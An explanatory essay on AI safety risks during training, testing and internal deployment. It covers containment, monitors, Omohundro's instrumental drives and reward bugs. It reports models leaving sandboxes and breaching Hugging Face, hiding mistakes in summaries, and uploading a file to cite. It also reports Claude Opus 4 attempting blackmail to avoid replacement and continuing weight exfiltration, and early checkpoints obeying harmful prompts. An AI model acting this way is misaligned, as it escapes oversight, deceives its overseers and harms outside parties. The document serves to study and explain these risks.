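# Safety risks from AI systems during development, testing and debugging

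## Why an unfinished AI system can do harm

An AI system can cause harm while its developers are still building, training or testing it. Developers now train and test language models by letting them run commands, edit files and call other software, often with thousands of copies working at once, and a mistake can affect people who have nothing to do with the work. Some risks come from ordinary engineering faults, such as a missing component or a network connection that nobody knew was open. There is also an older theoretical worry that a sufficiently capable system might work around the people testing it.

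### The stages of building a model

Companies build large language models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing and code. It has no tools and takes no actions at this stage. Pretraining produces a file of numbers, called weights, which hold what the model has learned. Developers save copies of the weights during training, and each copy, called a checkpoint, is a working model that somebody can load and run.

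Heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* describes post-training as refinement for specific tasks after the initial training on data. Much of this is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat behaviour that earns reward. By October 2025 every major general-purpose model went through RL, according to *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl. The model works inside a training environment, which consists of a task, some tools and files, and a grader. The grader is a program or model that decides whether an attempt earns reward.

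*Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published recipe for post-training, describes one attempt. The model writes text, which may include a tool call. The training software runs the tool and returns the result, and the model continues. The attempt ends when the model gives a final answer with no further tool call, when it uses up its allowance of calls or its maximum length, or when something crashes. Tests then compute the reward inside the same sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what the model's actions can reach, and the software destroys the sandbox. If the tests are poor, the model can earn reward in a way their designers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI thought this stage risky enough to issue safety guidelines for RL alone in September 2026, which The Indian Express summarises in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

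A model in this kind of RL is already an agent that takes actions through tools over many steps, and many such agents run at once. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes a platform on which a single machine hosts up to 800 small virtual machines or 3,200 containers, and the *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) mentions thousands of sandboxes running in parallel. No staff could read that many actions as they happen, so most RL must run unattended.

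Developers also test the model at intervals during training and again afterwards. Fortune (2026) defines an evaluation run as a single session in which a model gets a task inside a controlled environment and the developer logs its actions for review. Some of these runs are safeguards-off tests, in which the company measures the model's full capability by removing protections that the released product would have. CNN's Gold reports in *What went wrong* that companies often run such tests.

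The next stage is internal deployment, in which the company that built a model uses it before any release to customers. This stage can last weeks or months, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. Access also widens at this stage. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on an OpenAI statement of November 2026, employees can let an internal model reach more of the internet, the company's Slack, its code and its internal infrastructure.

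A model may act through tools at every stage after pretraining, though the word "deployment" can make this easy to miss. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines development as designing, training, fine-tuning and applying safeguards, and deployment as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks. By that definition, a model that writes its own company's code is already deployed, even if no customer sees it.

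### Two ways of being unfinished

A partly built system lacks components, training or safeguards which its developers intend it to have. That covers two rather different situations.

When programmers design a system part by part, they can identify what is missing. A stub may stand in for an unbuilt module and return a fixed or simplified answer, or the system may pursue a placeholder goal until the intended objective is ready. *Creating Friendly AI*, a proposal for a machine with an explicitly designed goal system, treats this kind of incompleteness as a matter of scheduling. Some parts of the goal system must be in place once the AI has any real general intelligence, and others by the time a "hard takeoff", a very rapid rise in capability, is even remotely possible. The proposal also includes a safeguard called a "controlled ascent", in which the AI holds off on such a rise while its programmers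 catch up. This safeguard works only if the AI complies with the request while its goals are still unfinished.

An AI model runs at every checkpoint in its training, and nothing labels what is still missing. It may lack a tendency that later training would have instilled, or safeguards that the developer would have put around it in the product, and either can be partly or wholly absent. In 2026, Anthropic said that the models in a set of hacking evaluations ran without the classifiers and monitoring that guard its public products but kept their safety training. The company sometimes tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety restraints altogether, but it did not use them in these evaluations. Delaney and colleagues point out that helpful-only snapshots of Mythos Preview existed alongside the standard model during training.

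Developers can know less about a half-trained model than about a program with a missing module. They can list what the program lacks and plan around it, but they mostly have to run a model checkpoint to find out what it does.

### Harm before the first customer

An unfinished AI system can harm people who never use it. Most product testers assume that harm begins with the customer. Car makers run crash tests and toy makers check for choking hazards because the main danger is to the buyer, while a faulty prototype fails in the workshop. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* compares the ideal case to employees wrecking souped-up trucks in a closed arena, with engines that work only inside it. A better comparison for AI, according to the article, comes from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who likens it to a new aeroplane that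 crashes during a test flight onto people who were never passengers.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, argued in January 2025 that merely possessing a powerful model, or using it in-house, can put outsiders at risk. Its paper, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, criticises the common practice in AI companies' safety policies of concentrating checks just before release. This practice would make sense if most of the risk came from malicious customers or mass adoption. The paper describes three ways that possession or internal use can endanger outsiders.

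The first risk is theft, since anyone who copies the weights has the model. A test shortly before release does little to prevent this. METR notes that a company can end the risk from a model's use by withdrawing the public service or stopping internal use, but the weights remain worth stealing even if training stops for good. Delaney and colleagues judge that stealing an internal model is probably no easier than stealing one already on the market, and possibly harder. Theft is therefore not a particular weakness of unreleased models, but METR's point still means that security has to be in place as soon as the weights exist, whatever the release date.

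Employees could also use an unfinished system to do harm. They may have access to helpful-only variants and to models more capable than any on sale. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) observes that internal deployment lacks the external accountability that comes with a launch. These conditions give employees an opportunity to do harm, but the level of risk depends on how many people have access and how closely the company monitors them.

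The remaining route to harm that METR describes is a model that pursues goals nobody intended. It might sabotage research, copy its weights to machines outside the company's control or recruit human supporters, and METR thought this could happen even during training. This was largely conjecture in January 2025, but by autumn 2026 there were actual cases, most of them much milder than METR's examples. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists several that OpenAI disclosed. During training of the GPT-5.6 series, instances of the model put instructions into their summaries to hide mistakes or misaligned behaviour from the user. An unreleased model that had already found the right answer to a question about lakes uploaded a file to the internet to have something to cite. Transformer reports a more serious case, in which internal OpenAI models broke into a database of Hugging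 Face, a company that hosts AI tools, during a test in July 2026.

METR calls testing before release likely necessary but insufficient. It also wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities earlier, before widespread internal use at the latest, to forecast what a model will be able to do before training it, and to secure the weights before building anything more powerful.

### Tests that may themselves be unsafe

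Earlier testing faces a difficulty that Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) had already described in *The AGI Containment Problem*. They expect that the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human ability across most mental tasks, will probably appear in an experiment, perhaps as a surprise, from a design meant for something narrower.

Suppose a team trains an AI as capable as one of the smartest people to play *Super Mario Brothers*, with a high score as its only objective. It starts by running and jumping. To score as high as possible, it then explores everything else the game allows, including effects that a programmer would call bugs. To the AI, these are as much a part of the world as electricity is to people. Human players have already found bugs that let them skip levels, and some that let them run their own code. A player who can run code can set the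 score to the largest number its four-byte field will hold, 2,147,483,647 (2³¹ − 1).

The AI might stop there. But test software sometimes copies a score into a larger number format before passing it on, in which case the AI could get a much higher score by reaching beyond the game. So it looks for flaws in the software that runs the game. If it finds them, it is now running code on a real server, after two escapes that each raised its score by many orders of magnitude. Depending on how the team has set up that server, it might discover the internet and other games of Mario with low scores. Babcock and colleagues say only that the result could be harmless or quite problematic. All of this could happen without malice or a fault in the AI's reasoning, because the score poorly represented what the team wanted and the AI could raise it by breaking out of the test environment.

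A team tests an AI system because it does not yet know the system's abilities or motives, and any useful test gives the system something to interact with. If the system can find security flaws that nobody knew of, and its goals give it a reason to use them, the test itself gives it an opportunity to do harm. The team has no other good way to learn this beforehand. In the paper's words, "the tests that would reveal whether testing is safe are not necessarily safe themselves". Even a test that does no harm can leave the team with a false belief, because an AI that recognises a test has a reason to pass it whether or not it has the property being tested.

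Developers test a system to learn whether it is safe, but the test itself may be unsafe, and this problem is worse when capability rises quickly. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) distinguishes a gradual rise, during which people can learn about a system by experiment, from a sudden one. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, earlier results are a fair guide to whether the next test is safe. After a large jump, they are not, and the team must rely on a container that would hold a system much more capable than expected, which takes much more than disconnecting the network. The July 2026 break-in, which happened during an evaluation of hacking ability, shows that the problem can matter well short of a sudden jump.

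### When the objections hold

Unfinished systems are usually weak. Babcock and colleagues accepted this about the systems being researched in 2016, and thought they needed no more than "light" containment, meaning measures about as easy to adopt as a software library. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applied similar reasoning to the company's own models. Models with "High" capability needed safeguards before deployment, and only those at the next level, "Critical", also needed them during development.

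An unfinished system may be an early checkpoint, which is weak because its training has not got far, or a fully trained model that still awaits its safeguards. The second kind lacks nothing in ability, and Delaney and colleagues observe that a company's most capable system is typically an internal one. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports on a METR investigation of November 2026 that credited three unreleased models with much of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Staff who used the most capable one estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be unaided. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews and deserves little weight as a measurement, but the models are plainly capable. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that in August 2026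 OpenAI paused internal work on Astra, a model it thought might reach the company's Critical level for hacking, until the work met stricter security controls. The objection that unfinished systems are too weak to do harm holds only for those that someone has shown to have little capability.

Another common reply is that people can simply switch the system off. Babcock and colleagues answer at the start of their 2016 paper that containment is essentially the problem of making that work. Somebody, or a tripwire (an automatic check that raises an alarm or halts a run when the run crosses a set limit), has to notice the trouble in time, and the stop mechanism has to function. The system must also be corrigible, meaning that it helps its developers correct it or at least doesn't resist. According to the 2017 paper, developers are very unlikely to get corrigibility right on the first try.

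Recent evidence suggests that shutting down an AI system works better than one might expect, provided that someone is monitoring it. OpenAI replayed the record of the Hugging Face incident through monitors that it had since expanded. They raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. A replay of a known incident is an easy test, but when a model in training reached the internet in September 2026, the live system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to look three minutes later. The automatic stop failed, however, and engineers had to halt the run by hand, as Arutz Sheva's *מודל פרץ מגבלות* reports. Shutting a system down works well against harm that takes hours to unfold under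 observation, but it does not help once the model's weights have been stolen.

Run length also matters, because a longer run leaves more time for something to go wrong between checks and for the surroundings to change. OpenAI describes an internal model that detected that a resource it had been using was gone, then explored other machines and tried, without success, to explore some that belonged to other employees. The company rated this as low in severity. A fixed limit on tool calls per attempt, as in *Rufus-Air*, leaves less room for such exploration.

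Most testing harms nobody. After OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which its model Claude could have obtained internet access. It found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500 (Willison, 2026). Four of the six runs affected the same organisation. The prompts had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that helped run the tests, Claude did have access, and it treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise.

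That low rate is less reassuring than it looks because the runs are not independent. One false belief about the network affects every run that depends on it. The incidents also add to METR's account by showing that harm does not require a strange goal. A model doing its assigned task with wrong information from its developers was enough. The company learned of the incidents only by looking for them. If the network had been closed, the same behaviour would have harmed no outside organisation, so the objection is right on this point, provided somebody has checked that there is no outside connection.

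Developers have reasons to give these conditions up. Agents learn to use tools by using them, and realistic work is rarely short or sealed off. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that stricter standards for its training and test environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and Babcock and colleagues had predicted in 2017 that teams in a race would refuse any containment that made them fall behind. But according to IT之家, OpenAI now keeps the live internet out of the environments in which it trains its frontier models, so a large developer can evidently train without it. Isolation is harder to maintain in internal deployment, because employees connect the model to the outside themselves to get work out of it.

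## Missing and placeholder goals

A planner is a program that lists possible plans, predicts the result of each, scores the results and carries out the plan with the highest score. Its goals are in the scoring code. Programmers rarely finish every part of a planner before first running it, because running a program is the quickest way to find its faults. A planner may therefore carry out plans before its scoring code is finished.

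### A planner with parts missing

In an invented example, a team is building a program to free disk space on a server that several groups share. The planner lists three plans in this order: delete another group's backups, compress some old log files, and do nothing. The finished system will award one point for each gigabyte freed and subtract 50 points for destroying other people's data.

Before the team has written either rule, a stub returns 0 for every plan. The planner can still act, because doing nothing is just one of three plans with equal scores and the program has to pick one. Programs commonly take the first plan as the best so far and replace it whenever a later plan scores higher. No later plan scores above 0, so the program keeps the first plan and deletes the backups. If the programmer had written "at least as high" instead of "higher", each plan would have replaced the one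 before it, and the program would have chosen the last plan, which is to do nothing. The choice depends on the order of the list and the comparison sign, and nobody on the team thought of either as a decision about goals.

The team then writes the task score but leaves the side-effect penalty for later.

| Plan | Task score | Penalty in the finished system | Score with the penalty missing | Score in the finished system |
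|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the backups | 12 | 50 | 12 | −38 |
| Compress old logs | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Now the program deletes the backups regardless of the list's order. To gain two gigabytes, it picks the plan that the finished system would rank last, 48 points below the best one. This is worse than the all-zero stub, which led to deletion only because of how the list happened to be ordered. The missing penalty would have done no harm if the planner had found only the two harmless plans. But a better planner can generate more plans, which makes it more likely that one of them gains a little on the task by doing what the penalty was meant to prevent. Testing may not reveal the fault, because the unfinished planner does better than the finished one if the team looks only at how much space the program frees.

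A crude placeholder penalty, such as 5 points for any deletion, would have protected the backups, because any penalty above 2 points reverses the planner's choice. A penalty that is far too large makes the planner do nothing, which is fine on a file server but not in a program that runs a cooling pump. The team could also write the stub so that it halts the program instead of returning a number, or have the planner print its chosen plan without carrying it out.

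The team could also write the penalty before the task score. Deleting the backups would then score −50 and the other two plans would tie at 0, so list order would only break the tie between two harmless plans.

### Why different goals lead to similar subgoals

In the disk example, one harmful plan happened to score well. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that some harmful plans score well under almost any goal. He called the resulting tendencies "drives" and said that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have them unless something explicitly counteracted them.

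Omohundro's standard example, from *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. An unplugged robot wins no games, so it acquires the subgoal of not being unplugged. More computing power and money for chess books and tutors would also help it win, so it acquires the subgoal of getting these too. Omohundro notes that the robot's scoring gives no negative weight to murder. The disk planner has the same kind of gap, though with far less at stake.

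The reasoning hardly depends on chess. If a placeholder goal earns *r* points for each day the system runs, and the planner looks *N* days ahead, the system loses (*N* − *k*) × *r* points by being switched off after *k* days. At 10 points a day over 30 days, the disk program would lose 200 points if somebody switched it off on day 10. With no penalty in place, it would favour any plan that prevented this and lost fewer than 200 points. A chess goal would change the value of *r*, but any positive value gives the system a reason to keep running. The system has a similar reason to acquire more computing power or storage if that raises *r*.

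A placeholder goal can therefore be trivial and still produce these subgoals. The all-zero stub does not produce them, because the system scores 0 points however many days it runs. They appear when developers replace the stub with a partial goal. The system may then also have a reason to keep the placeholder. Omohundro expects the chess robot to resist a change that would make it play checkers as well, since it would then play less chess. This kind of resistance matters a great deal during debugging.

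A system may also be able to satisfy a placeholder goal without doing the intended task. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) describes a chess robot that keeps a count of its wins in memory. If its goal is to maximize that count, it can simply increase the number and stop playing. Omohundro says the problem goes away if the goal describes what the designers want to happen in the world. But such a goal is harder to write than one that reads a counter, and a programmer who needs something temporary is likely to use the counter.

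*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reduces the case for self-protection to a single inference: if a system should play good chess, and can't play when it is off, it should try to stay on. Omohundro is puzzled that very smart people still dispute this. The inference is valid, but it assumes that the system predicts that being switched off will affect its score, looks far enough ahead for this to matter, and has some action that would prevent the shutdown. A disk planner that scores only the next hour and can only compress or delete files does not meet these conditions.

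*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), from Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems project, goes further and argues that an algorithm's goal has no meaning outside the search space in which people defined it. On this view, a chess program could not step outside chess to pursue its goal, whatever its computing power. This is right about ordinary chess programs, which search through legal moves, because no legal move can prevent a shutdown. It is less convincing as a general rule, because even a limited set of actions can have effects outside the task. In the *Super Mario Brothers* example of Babcock and colleagues, the AI only presses buttons, yet software faults let those button presses reach the server. The search space of an agent that can run commands includes much of the machine it runs on. Developers therefore have to consider what a system's actions can affect,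 as well as what its goal describes.

Some goals are exceptions to the basic AI drives. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of a system whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. Omohundro lists three unusual cases in which a system would want to change its own goals. It might have a goal that refers to its own stored goals, it might save space by deleting parts of its goals that it never expects to use, or it might adopt a taste for retaliation to deter attackers. He thinks designers are unlikely to build systems of the first two kinds.

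*Safe Baby AGI* (Bieger, Thórisson and Wang, 2015) raises a more practical objection. Any real system has limited time, knowledge and computing power, and may have many goals that constrain one another. It might never consider whether people threaten it, or it might regard them as valuable partners. It would also know that it makes mistakes, and that a failed attempt to seize power could lead to its own destruction. The objection applies strongly to elaborate plots but less to small steps, such as keeping a process alive or using a spare machine, which need little planning and carry little risk for the system.

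Babcock and colleagues suggested in 2017 that the thesis is useful even if it is false, as an upper bound on how difficult an AI might be to contain. This seems sensible when designing a sandbox, but developers can't use the thesis to predict what a particular system will do.

### What to build first

The order in which developers build a system's parts matters if a missing penalty can do so much damage. Proposals for safe general AI differ on what must exist before the system becomes capable.

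#### The goal system first

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) proposes that developers keep an AI's goal system ahead of its abilities. He advises commercial projects that might eventually produce a superhuman AI to build each structural feature of the goal system one step before the AI needs it, and to do the tenth of the work on goal content that yields nine-tenths of the benefit. He says non-profit projects, such as his own at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), should work two or more steps ahead.

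Before an AI can resist changes to its goals, or work out that protecting its goals would help achieve them, it must regard those goals as possibly wrong and treat what its programmers tell it as evidence about the right ones. It would then treat a placeholder goal as an estimate of the intended goal, and a correction as information rather than a loss. Later, when it can understand its own design, it must also be able to consider that the programmers may have designed the goal system itself wrongly.

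Yudkowsky illustrates the danger of the opposite order with Eurisko, an early program by Douglas Lenat that improved its own problem-solving rules. He thinks Lenat took a real though tiny risk in switching it on, because the only safeguard was that a very rapid rise in capability happened to be impossible. As far as he knows, nobody considered the risk. He contrasts this with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists took the risk of igniting the atmosphere seriously and wrote a paper to rule it out, even though they allegedly put the chance at three in a million.

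The planner example supports Yudkowsky's order, since the backups are safe throughout if the penalty is written first. But his account shows that developers cannot follow the order completely. Part of the goal system has to refer to the AI's knowledge of its own code, so nobody can build that part until the AI has such knowledge. He also points out that the timing of a rapid rise in capability depends on computing power and on how well the AI rewrites itself, not on how much of the goal system the programmers have finished.

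Yudkowsky therefore suggests a brake that works even in a primitive self-improving program. The program counts its own improvements. If it normally makes 1,000 a day but reaches 50,000 within 24 hours, it alerts the programmers, saves its state and shuts down. It checks the count after every improvement because a great deal can happen in an hour. In another version, the limit applies to improvements that no programmer has approved, so the team can leave for two weeks without the program changing too much. He admits that the counter would miss a few very large improvements, or a system that became dangerous within the first 50,000. The counter is still useful because it doesn't depend on the program's unfinished goals.

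Bieger and colleagues object that nobody yet knows how a general AI would work, so safeguards designed beforehand rest on weak conjecture. This seems a fair criticism of the 2001 proposal, which assumes a system with explicitly represented goals that programmers can inspect and extend. Language models have no explicit goal component for developers to fill in.

#### Limited systems that build later ones

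Omohundro (2013), in *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*, compares developing safe AI to building a stone arch. An arch is unstable until it is finished, so ancient builders laid the stones over a wooden form and removed the wood when the arch could stand. He proposes a sequence of AI systems, each provably safe, that developers would use to build more powerful and less limited successors. Early systems would model human values and forms of government, and construct proofs that the next systems are safe. He took the post from *Autonomous technology and the greater human good*, which describes using formal methods to make the early systems provably safe but limited.

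This approach is attractive because no powerful system ever runs without its safeguards. The system at each stage has everything it needs for its narrow task, and its limits do not depend on it having the right values. In the disk example, the first version would only be able to compress files. It would need no penalty for deletion, and the team could use it while working out what the penalty for later versions should cover.

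The proofs are the difficult part of Omohundro's strategy. He acknowledges that it needs many new insights and technologies, including much more work on formalising human strengths and virtues. *Groundwork for AGI safety engineering*, a post from MIRI, warns that a formal proof is only strong probabilistic evidence, because its assumptions may be wrong. One commenter disagreed, arguing that formal methods can prove, for instance, that a program's goals will change only in specified ways. Both claims can be true, since someone might prove that the disk planner always subtracts its penalty and still be wrong about which files belong to another group.

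The post also describes two paradoxes that affect simplified models of self-modifying AI. The first is the Löbian obstacle. Roughly, a system that relies on formal proof cannot in general prove that another system using equally strong reasoning will reach only true conclusions, so it has trouble trusting a successor that reasons as it does. The second is the procrastination paradox, in which a system can keep putting off a necessary action because it can always prove that a later version will take it. Both bear directly on scaffolding because they arise when one system approves the next, though neither shows that scaffolding is impossible.

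#### A system that starts ignorant

Bieger and colleagues propose building a learning system that starts with little knowledge and few resources, then educating it. They argue that even with the full source code, developers can't predict how an adaptive system will behave in the long term in a complex environment, because so much depends on its experience. They therefore want developers to control that experience by keeping the system in a restricted setting and teaching it peaceful ways to reach its goals, the value of relationships and the risks of aggression. Developers would also watch for rapid self-improvement or attempts to gain resources, and let the system develop only as far as they were comfortable with.

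This approach has two strengths. Developers can study a working system instead of guessing at its properties. A weak system also gives them time because, the paper argues, no single step would take it from relatively harmless to a threat to humanity. Education overlaps with Yudkowsky's approach, since he too expects programmers to teach the AI much of what its goals contain, in an order that avoids disastrous mistakes. The two approaches differ over how much structure the AI needs before teaching begins.

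The MIRI post explains why that structure might matter. People can teach a child not to deceive because the child's brain already supplies much of what the lesson leaves out. An AI taught not to state what it believes to be false may still mislead by omission. Good behaviour while a system is weak may also fail to predict how it will behave once it is more powerful. A commenter on the post disagreed and proposed raising an early AI in something like a pre-school, while its mind was simple enough to inspect for deception. That would help if its mind stayed that simple until the lessons ended.

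Modern language models also don't meet the paper's starting condition. Bieger and colleagues write that an AI is unlikely to consider using skills it doesn't have, and they single out learning to read and gaining internet access as steps that could give it vast amounts of knowledge. Pretraining supplies much of that knowledge before developers start teaching a model how to behave.

### A missing dataset in a trained model

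Something close to the missing penalty has happened. In May 2025 Anthropic published a system card (a report on a model's testing and properties) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic had tested Opus 4 repeatedly during fine-tuning, so the card covers early checkpoints as well as the finished model.

The most concerning results came from system prompts, the top-level instructions a developer supplies at the start of an interaction. When these contained harmful instructions, early checkpoints often complied, even in extreme cases. In simulated settings, they gave advice on terrorist attacks and tried to buy drugs, stolen identities and weapons-grade nuclear material. In another test, the system prompt made the model part of a medical advice app that sold sham products, and the early versions followed such prompts in almost every case.

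Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts, so the model had no fine-tuning examples of how to respond to them. The company restored the dataset, but it did not think the omission was the only cause, and it needed several kinds of training changes to deal with the problem. The finished model very rarely complied. When it did, the tester had usually combined a harmful system prompt with long passages written in the model's voice for it to continue.

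This case is only partly like a stub that somebody forgot to replace. Adding the penalty completes the repair in the disk planner, but Anthropic still had work to do after putting the missing data back. Because Anthropic made other changes as well, the improvement does not show how much of the trouble the omission had caused.

Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an outside organisation, to test one of the early checkpoints before the repair. Apollo found more strategic deception than in any other leading model it had studied, and advised against deploying that version even inside the company. Anthropic attributed these results largely, but not entirely, to the model's excessive obedience, since most of Apollo's system prompts told it to pursue some goal "at any cost". Anthropic did not have results from the same tests on the finished model, but judged from similar scenarios that its behaviour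 was now roughly in line with that of other released models. That judgement may well be right, but repeating Apollo's tests would have provided stronger evidence.

Unlike a stub, which returns whatever its programmer wrote, a model can fill in missing instructions from its training data. Anthropic's pretraining data included around 150,000 transcripts from a published experiment about a fictional misaligned AI, but not the system prompts that explained the fictional setting. When a prompt used the experiment's distinctive format, an early checkpoint sometimes supplied the missing instructions itself. In one case, it reminded itself to protect the interests of the experiment's fictional chicken company before answering "How are you?" Further training removed most, but not all, of this behaviour.

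The card also reports that when Opus 4 believed it had already begun copying its weights out of Anthropic's control, it generally continued. Anthropic found that its ordinary training did not substantially penalise this, and it added specific countermeasures so late that the behaviour was still largely present in the released model. The company was not worried about an escape, because it believed its security would stop a model of that ability and because the model generally avoided starting such attempts.

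### When goals are learned

During RL, a grader scores a language model's attempts, and training turns those scores into tendencies. Unlike the planner, the model does not score its plans with a written function before it acts. If the grader gives 0 to every attempt in the disk example, there is nothing to reinforce, and the model keeps behaving as its earlier training left it. Its choice then depends on the text it learned from, as the planner's choice depended on list order. If the grader gives 12 points for deleting the backups and 10 for compressing the logs, training favours deletion, just as the planner did.

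The two cases differ most in how they are repaired. Once the team writes the planner's missing penalty, the planner's next choice is correct. A trained model has already learned to delete, and a corrected grader can change that only through more training. The team then has to test whether the new behaviour holds in situations the training did not cover. A gap in training is also harder to spot than a stub. Anthropic learned of its missing dataset by investigating odd behaviour.

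Omohundro's drives apply less directly here. Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues distinguish systems that predict the results of their actions from systems that repeat patterns reinforced by training, in *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*. The chess robot is the first kind, because it protects itself on the basis of a forecast. A system that makes no such forecasts cannot reason that it should stay switched on, but it can still acquire a similar habit without anyone intending it. If an action happens to give it more computing power, and its measured performance improves as a result, the feedback will reinforce taking resources.

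Language models can do at least some of the forecasting when a prompt leads them to it. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4 was instructed to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. It then read emails which implied that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. It attempted blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails said that the replacement shared its values and was more capable. The scenario left it only two options, blackmailing the engineer or accepting replacement. Anthropic reports that the model strongly preferred ethical means, such as pleading with decision-makers, when it had them. So the model could reason from its goals to protecting itself, but in a test that prompted it to consider those goals and limited its options. Anthropic found no sign of this tendency in ordinary use.

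The early checkpoints fit Omohundro's picture even less well. When asked about their goals, they gave answers ranging from silly (spreading internet memes) to malicious (ending human civilisation), and their behaviour varied widely between sessions. Anthropic found no significant sign of a coherent hidden goal in any checkpoint it tested, and a system without a stable goal has no stable reason to protect itself. However, the checkpoints readily adopted whatever goal the system prompt gave them, so in practice the prompt served as the placeholder. Instructions to pursue a goal "at any cost" amount to a task score with the penalty removed, which may partly explain why Apollo's results were so bad.

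This evidence comes from one developer and concerns a model that is now more than a year old. More capable models may be better at pursuing a goal consistently. For half-trained models like these, though, obeying harmful instructions seems to have been a more immediate danger than pursuing goals of their own. Developers can test for this obedience at each checkpoint before they connect the model to real tools. They can also compare the datasets used in a training run with the ones they meant to include, which should have revealed Anthropic's omission without the need to infer it from the model's behaviour.

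## Debugging a system that acts

Correcting a faulty grader in RL does not undo what the model has already learned, as with the model that learned to delete backups. In ordinary software, by contrast, a programmer who finds a fault can correct the line and run the program again.

Training also makes a bug in the objective worse. A backup program that loses one file in 1,000 will keep losing files at about that rate, but if a grader wrongly passes one attempt in 1,000, that attempt earns reward, the model produces more like it, and the share can rise for as long as training lasts. The average reward rises too, as it would in a healthy run, so it doesn't reveal the bug. If the model is an agent, it has also been running commands during training, and fixing the code or the weights doesn't undo their effects.

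### A reward with the wrong sign

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe a bug of this kind at OpenAI. They were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a positive tone. People looked at four continuations of a passage and picked the best, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. They then used RL to maximise this quantity:

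R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)]

Here x is the passage, y is the continuation and r is the reward model's score. The original model gives the continuation probability ρ, and the model in training gives it probability π. The second term is a penalty scaled by β, which grows as the model in training gives more probability to text that the original would rarely produce. Its average is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty keeps the text coherent and close enough to ordinary writing for the reward model's scores to be meaningful.

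Then somebody reorganised the code and accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues write that this would usually produce incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The model kept writing natural language while optimising for negative sentiment. Most likely, the two reversals cancelled out for the penalty but not for the score, so training maximised −r − β log(π/ρ). Some invented figures, with β at 0.5, show the difference.

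| Continuation | r | log(π/ρ) | Correct objective | Whole formula reversed | Only r reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful and fluent | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| Obscene and fluent | −3 | 1 | −3.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Gibberish | −1 | 10 | −6 | 6 | −4 |

If the bug had reversed the whole formula, the model would have learned to write gibberish. Because it reversed only the score, obscene text ranks highest instead. With enough training, the correct objective multiplies the original probability of each text by e^(r/β), apart from a common scaling factor. On these figures, that makes the cheerful text about 55 times more likely and the obscene text about 400 times less likely. Reversing r makes the obscene text about 400 times more likely, while gibberish stays rare because the original model hardly ever writes it.

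In the real run, the model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening passage. The instructions had told the human labellers to give such text very low ratings, and the reversed sign rewarded the model for low ratings.

The researchers were asleep, so nobody noticed the problem until training had finished. They suggest that a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line, would have let a labeller halt the run. This is a good idea, but it only works if somebody is reading the model's current output. In some of the paper's experiments, people finished all their labelling before RL began, so no labeller would have been there to stop the run, and a run like that needs an automatic check that can halt it.

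A check on the range of the reward would probably have missed the fault. The researchers had scaled the reward model's scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the original model's text, and both figures stay the same if every score changes sign. A better test would run one cheerful and one gloomy continuation through the whole reward calculation and block the training run unless the cheerful one scored higher.

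An objective can be wrong even when the code is correct. The same team trained models to summarise news articles and Reddit posts, and the main models learned to copy whole sentences, 98% of the time for news articles. Labellers preferred the copied summaries to human-written ones in 84% of comparisons for news and 96% for Reddit, which the paper calls worrisome. These surprisingly good results were the clue that the fault lay in the labellers' habits. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and the instructions did not tell labellers to penalise it. Some labellers also seem to have judged accuracy by looking for copied text, because that is quick.

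### Reward code that could read the reasoning

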